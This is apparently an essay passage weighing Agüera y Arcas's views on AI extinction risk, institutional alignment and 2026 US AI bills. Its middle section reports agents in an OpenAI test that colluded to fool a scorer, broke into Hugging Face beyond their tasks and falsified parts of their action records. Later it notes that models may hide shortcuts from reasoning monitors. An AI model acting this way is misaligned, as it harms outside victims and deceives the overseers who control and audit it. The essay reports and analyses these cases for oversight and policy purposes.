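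They find something similar inside AI models. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often produce what looks like a debate between different perspectives, with questions and corrections. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, they found that it helped explain the models' better accuracy on hard problems. They expect billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents to form an intelligence that grows "like a city".

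AI may well develop that way, but people wouldn't necessarily be safe, since a group can be more dangerous than any of its members. Evans and colleagues say "power must check power" and want people to design institutions that make this happen, an idea they call institutional alignment. They don't claim that many agents will automatically restrain one another.

### The agents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it.

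OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them had impossible tasks because of an unintended flaw in the test. They began working together on ways to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR's exact counts may be off, because the record was so large that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read it, and they say these agents are often unreliable.

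According to The Decoder, METR says Anthropic has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. It wants companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

Agüera y Arcas can fairly point out that people at OpenAI made serious mistakes and that humanity did not go extinct. In 2023 he and his co-authors said that flawed AI was more likely to cause mass death than superintelligent AI, and these agents were flawed. They spent days trying to get around a check on their work that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. They also still depended on people, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended.

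His critics have the stronger argument on control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes agents that escaped OpenAI's control, so loss of control is now a present harm. The agents broke into another company because doing so looked useful for reaching their goal, much as instrumental convergence predicts, and they needed no urge to dominate. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

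The incident gives even more reason to doubt that many minds will keep one another in check. The agents formed a small society with leaders and delegated work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Together they achieved things that none could have managed alone, as Evans and colleagues would expect. But by July 11 the vast majority of agents using the shared channel had joined the attack, cooperating against the interests of the people who were supposed to be in charge.

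### The odds

None of this gives a probability of extinction, and Richards and colleagues don't offer one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has given a personal estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). Using the previous section's arithmetic, a 10 percent chance means 800 million expected deaths. Hubinger also considers current models low-risk, so the two sides disagree mostly about the risk from future models.

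Hubinger's number makes the disagreement clearer, but it is still a judgment, and there are no past cases to check it against. Swoboda and colleagues note that leading experts differ so widely that at least one group must be fundamentally wrong. Agüera y Arcas has changed his own view a little. In 2023 he and his co-authors compared extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, but in the 2025 book he calls worrying about a hostile superintelligence more sensible than fixating on an asteroid, because AI is developing so fast.

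A person can consistently believe that general AI exists and that extinction is unlikely. Agüera y Arcas's reasons, especially AI's dependence on people, make a good case that today's systems won't kill everyone, but a much weaker case about systems that can do most research and physical work themselves.

AI might cause a catastrophe without a rogue superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues describe a view, which they attribute in part to Boudreaux, an expert at the research organization RAND, that AI could cause a slow-moving disaster as existing problems get worse. Disinformation could make it harder for people in a country to agree on what is happening, job losses could make its politics angrier, and reliance on AI could make every failure more damaging. The country might then collapse after a shock it would once have survived. Richards and colleagues accept that AI could break down the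 social fabric and democracy, but say these risks "may not be existential".

If harms can accumulate like this, that supports Agüera y Arcas's case for dealing with them now but makes it harder to call existential risk remote, at least if existential risk includes a permanent collapse. Swoboda and colleagues add that someone still has to study the worst scenarios to learn which present harms lead toward them.

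Agüera y Arcas has never claimed that AI will behave well by nature. In the book he says that asking whether AI will be our boss is less absurd than asking the same about wheat, because AI can imitate jealous and controlling people. He adds that people would rarely want this from an AI, especially one that can do more lasting and consequential things than chat. This concedes a good deal to people who worry about rogue AI. If AI can behave like that, depending on people and learning from human language are not enough to make it safe, and somebody has to make sure it behaves better before it has much power.

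## What the position implies for regulation and AI laboratories

In 2023, Richards and colleagues wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI and leave research on it mostly free. They asked for laws against "inappropriate deployment" and laws that make AI development more transparent. They didn't draft any rules, but a deployment rule might specify when the police may use facial recognition, for instance, or what tests a medical system must pass before a hospital relies on it.

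Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors opposed controlling advanced AI research as tightly as nuclear weapons research, and suspected that most AI researchers would oppose it too. They expected everyone to accept keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. They also worried that rules written with a superintelligence in mind would suit other problems badly, and their main example was the open release of models.

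### The dispute over open release

A company releases a model openly when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. People who fear a rogue AI have good reason to object, because nobody can recall the copies or switch them all off, and users can strip out the safeguards. Richards and colleagues accept that limits on releasing models or their training data make sense if the aim is to stop a networked AI from escaping human control.

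Limits on open models make AI less transparent and less competitive. Outside researchers who have a model's weights and data can look for bias without asking the company's permission. A small firm can build on an open model instead of renting one from a competitor. Without open models, a few large companies would know the most about AI and sell most of it, which is the concentration of power that Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors warn about.

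The conflict is real, but it doesn't separate extinction risk from present harms as neatly as they suggest. Open models also help people who make fake videos or run scams, and the four put manipulation at the top of their list of harms. A regulator who cared only about present harms would still have to weigh fraud against competition and research on bias. A government could also restrict only the most capable models and let vetted researchers inspect them. That would preserve much of the scrutiny but little of the competition, since a firm can't build a product on a model it is only allowed to inspect.

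Their other example is less convincing. They fear that researchers who have to fill in questionnaires about existential risk may neglect to ask whether their work is reproducible or whether a model reinforces bias, but the same questionnaires can include those questions.

### Rules that serve both aims

Lawmakers who worry about catastrophe have often chosen transparency rules, the kind the four asked for. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that several states shifted from liability toward transparency after the fight over SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill that California's governor vetoed. Bills in California, New York and Michigan would require major developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks and how they secure their models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds signs of a consensus on publishing such safety plans.

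Outside testing and incident reports can serve both aims too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people who fear rogue AI learned something about loss of control, and Hugging Face, like any victim, had an interest in finding out what had happened. In September a coalition asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and binding federal standards, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, as well as Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has since given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

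How much these measures help with present harms depends on what a law requires companies to look for. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with a 2026 federal draft, the Great American AI Act. Both the state laws and the draft define catastrophic risk by death, serious injury or property damage. A hiring algorithm that turns away qualified women causes none of these, so a company could comply without ever mentioning it. The state laws also require the damage to come from a single incident, which excludes harm that builds up slowly. The federal draft drops that condition.

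Legislators can address both present AI harms and extinction risk in one law. Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), covers catastrophic risks "and other AI harms".

### Governing agents through institutions

By 2026 Agüera y Arcas was thinking less about individual rules and more about institutions. In the essay on agentic AI, which also appeared in *Science*, Evans and colleagues argue that people who expect a single runaway mind will write policies to prevent "a technology that may never exist". They would rather governments planned for very large numbers of agents working with people and with one another. They don't name the policies they are criticizing, so the charge is hard to assess. A rule requiring outside tests of powerful models, for example, is useful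 whether the danger comes from one system or thousands.

The main method of alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Evans and colleagues liken this to a parent correcting a child, and say it can't work for billions of agents. That doesn't follow as stated, because developers can correct a model once and then run any number of copies. But some failures appear only when many agents trade with, delegate to and copy one another, and a person who rates one answer at a time can't see those.

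As an alternative, Evans and colleagues propose institutional alignment, which means governing many AI agents through roles, rules and mutual checks, as courts and markets govern people. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles. Evans and colleagues want similar roles for AI agents, with people filling some of them, and they want as much effort to go into these institutions as into the agents.

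Agüera y Arcas and his coauthors give the example of a labor department whose AI audits a company's hiring algorithm for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that seems neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Suppose the algorithm selects 30 of every 100 men who apply and 18 of every 100 women. Women are then selected at 60 percent of the men's rate, and American regulators have long treated a figure below 80 percent as a warning sign. The AI could go through millions of applications to find out which requirement causes the gap, but someone would still have to decide whether the job needs that requirement.

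Evans and colleagues say governments should give such an auditor explicit values, including transparency, equity and due process. They don't say who would write these down or decide what equity means in a hiring dispute. Presumably officials would, and the next administration could tell the auditor to look for something else. To oversee the auditors, they propose that AI systems in different branches of government check one another, and that government and private systems also check each other. For example, a court's AI might examine whether an executive agency's AI meets constitutional standards.

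This helps only if the auditors make different mistakes. If two auditors each miss one problem in ten, independently, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they run on the same model and miss the same problems, both may miss one in ten. Few companies make leading models, so the labor department and the employer could easily be using the same company's model. An auditor might also side with the system it audits, as the agents in the July attack sided with one another.

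Human institutions can also deter misconduct through punishment, since a corrupt judge can lose a job or go to prison. It isn't clear what would deter an AI agent that can copy itself. Institutional alignment therefore still needs fairly trustworthy individual models, because good institutions can limit the damage when a few members misbehave but cope badly when most do.

### Who answers for a network of agents?

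Agüera y Arcas returned to the subject in September with Benjamin Bratton, a co-author of the earlier essay, and the Google executive James Manyika. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. People would then have to learn to govern whole networks of agents and humans. The suggestion that AGI is still to come fits a little awkwardly with Agüera y Arcas's announcement three years earlier that it was already here.

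In *Agent networks*, Neely (2026) highlights the essay's claim that such a network's intelligence will lie mostly in its "rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms". If so, a regulator who tests one model at a time will miss much of what matters. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, accepts that a network may perform equally well whether a person or an AI fills a given role, but objects that accountability is different because a named person has to own the system. A regulator can't easily inspect a group of agents that keeps changing, but can ask who designed it, what it is allowed to do and who answers when it goes wrong.

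That is a useful addition to institutional alignment, and much easier to put into law than a constitution for AI agents. Other Google DeepMind researchers have worked on designing the networks. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider auctions that would divide resources fairly among agents. They warn that an economy of agents is already forming with little planning and few barriers between it and the human economy, so trouble in one could spread to the other.

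### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The table is based on the account by Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main powers and limits |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
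| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft), Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding standards, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

How Agüera y Arcas would judge these bills can only be inferred from his essays. The FRONTIER Act probably comes closest to what he and his co-authors wanted in 2023, because it relies on outside checks and is the least prescriptive. The original version, introduced in July, required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

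It is harder to tell whether the four would support the MONITOR Act. Its license resembles the nuclear-style control they rejected, but it would apply to releasing a model, and they wanted laws against inappropriate deployment. They might still dislike the motive. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote of an "existential threat to humankind" and of researchers losing control of rogue agents, but also of Congress's failure to regulate social media.

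Agüera y Arcas would be most divided over the SAFE AI Act. It would let a government body cap the growth of AI capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The cap would control research to guard against something close to the runaway mind that Evans and colleagues doubt. But Evans and colleagues also wrote that no concentration of intelligence "should regulate itself", and the bill would put that into practice by placing evaluators inside the companies. Its liability rule covers unintended actions by a model, so it would seem to fit a case like the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect.

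Agüera y Arcas has a better reason to support the blocking powers than his 2023 essay suggests. Richards and colleagues were calm about extinction partly because people could intervene at checkpoints. But someone needs the legal authority to do so, and competing companies are unlikely to volunteer, so if his calm depends on checkpoints, he should want a regulator who can enforce them.

All three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, deal with dangerous advanced models, so someone who puts present harms first could fairly complain that Congress has the wrong priorities. That complaint is partly answered by the fact that states also legislate. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits and incident reports for frontier models, but it generally left AI's deployment and use to the states, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. If states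 handle hiring tools and surveillance while Congress handles frontier models, these issues compete less for any one legislature's time.

### What laboratories would do differently

Google DeepMind's leaders give catastrophic risk a higher priority than Agüera y Arcas does. Its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg signed the 2023 extinction statement, as Ibrahim did. Yet Legg shares much of the many-minds picture, so it is evidently possible to expect many minds instead of one and still worry about extinction. Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity* describes a paper, with Legg as one of its fourteen authors, that defines superintelligence as a system more capable than large human organizations. A well-coordinated group of human-level agents could meet that standard.

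The two views lead to different work. Someone who fears a rogue AI has reason to study individual models closely. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, for example, argue that laboratories should keep a model's written reasoning readable so that people can check it for scheming and deception. Their argument appears on the site of the DeepMind Institute, the Google forum that published Agüera y Arcas's essay with Bratton and Manyika. Training can make this check unreliable, because if developers penalize a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, it may learn to take them without mentioning them.

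That would also be a problem for Evans and colleagues, because an AI auditor that reads other agents' reasoning would miss whatever those agents have learned to leave out. Institutional alignment depends on this work on individual models.

Under Agüera y Arcas's approach, laboratories would also test how agents behave in groups. Bariach and Law (2026) likewise argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that building well-behaved models one at a time isn't enough. A laboratory could run thousands of agents together before release, limit what they can send each other, and record which person authorized each task. The July attack is a good reason to do this, whatever one thinks of the odds of extinction.

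### Does it matter that he works for Google?

Google stands to gain if regulators consider extinction remote, because licenses and limits on capability growth would slow its most important products. Agüera y Arcas is a Google vice president, so his arguments deserve careful checking, but Google's interest doesn't make them wrong. The claim that AI depends on human miners and chip makers has the same merit whether it comes from him or from the three Montreal academics who signed the same essay.

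His list of harms isn't especially convenient for Google either, since surveillance, manipulation and the concentration of wealth and power all implicate large technology companies. He and his co-authors also warned against limits on open release. Those limits would probably hurt Google less than competitors that give their models away, because Google keeps its most capable models closed.

Companies that stress catastrophic risk face the same suspicion. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that Anthropic seemed to have put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns in a draft bill it had circulated.

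His employment at Google matters more when he asks readers to accept a judgment they can't check, such as how unlikely extinction is. It also matters for his remedy, institutional alignment, because governments that adopted it would need a great many AI systems to audit other AI systems, and Google would be one of the few companies able to sell them.
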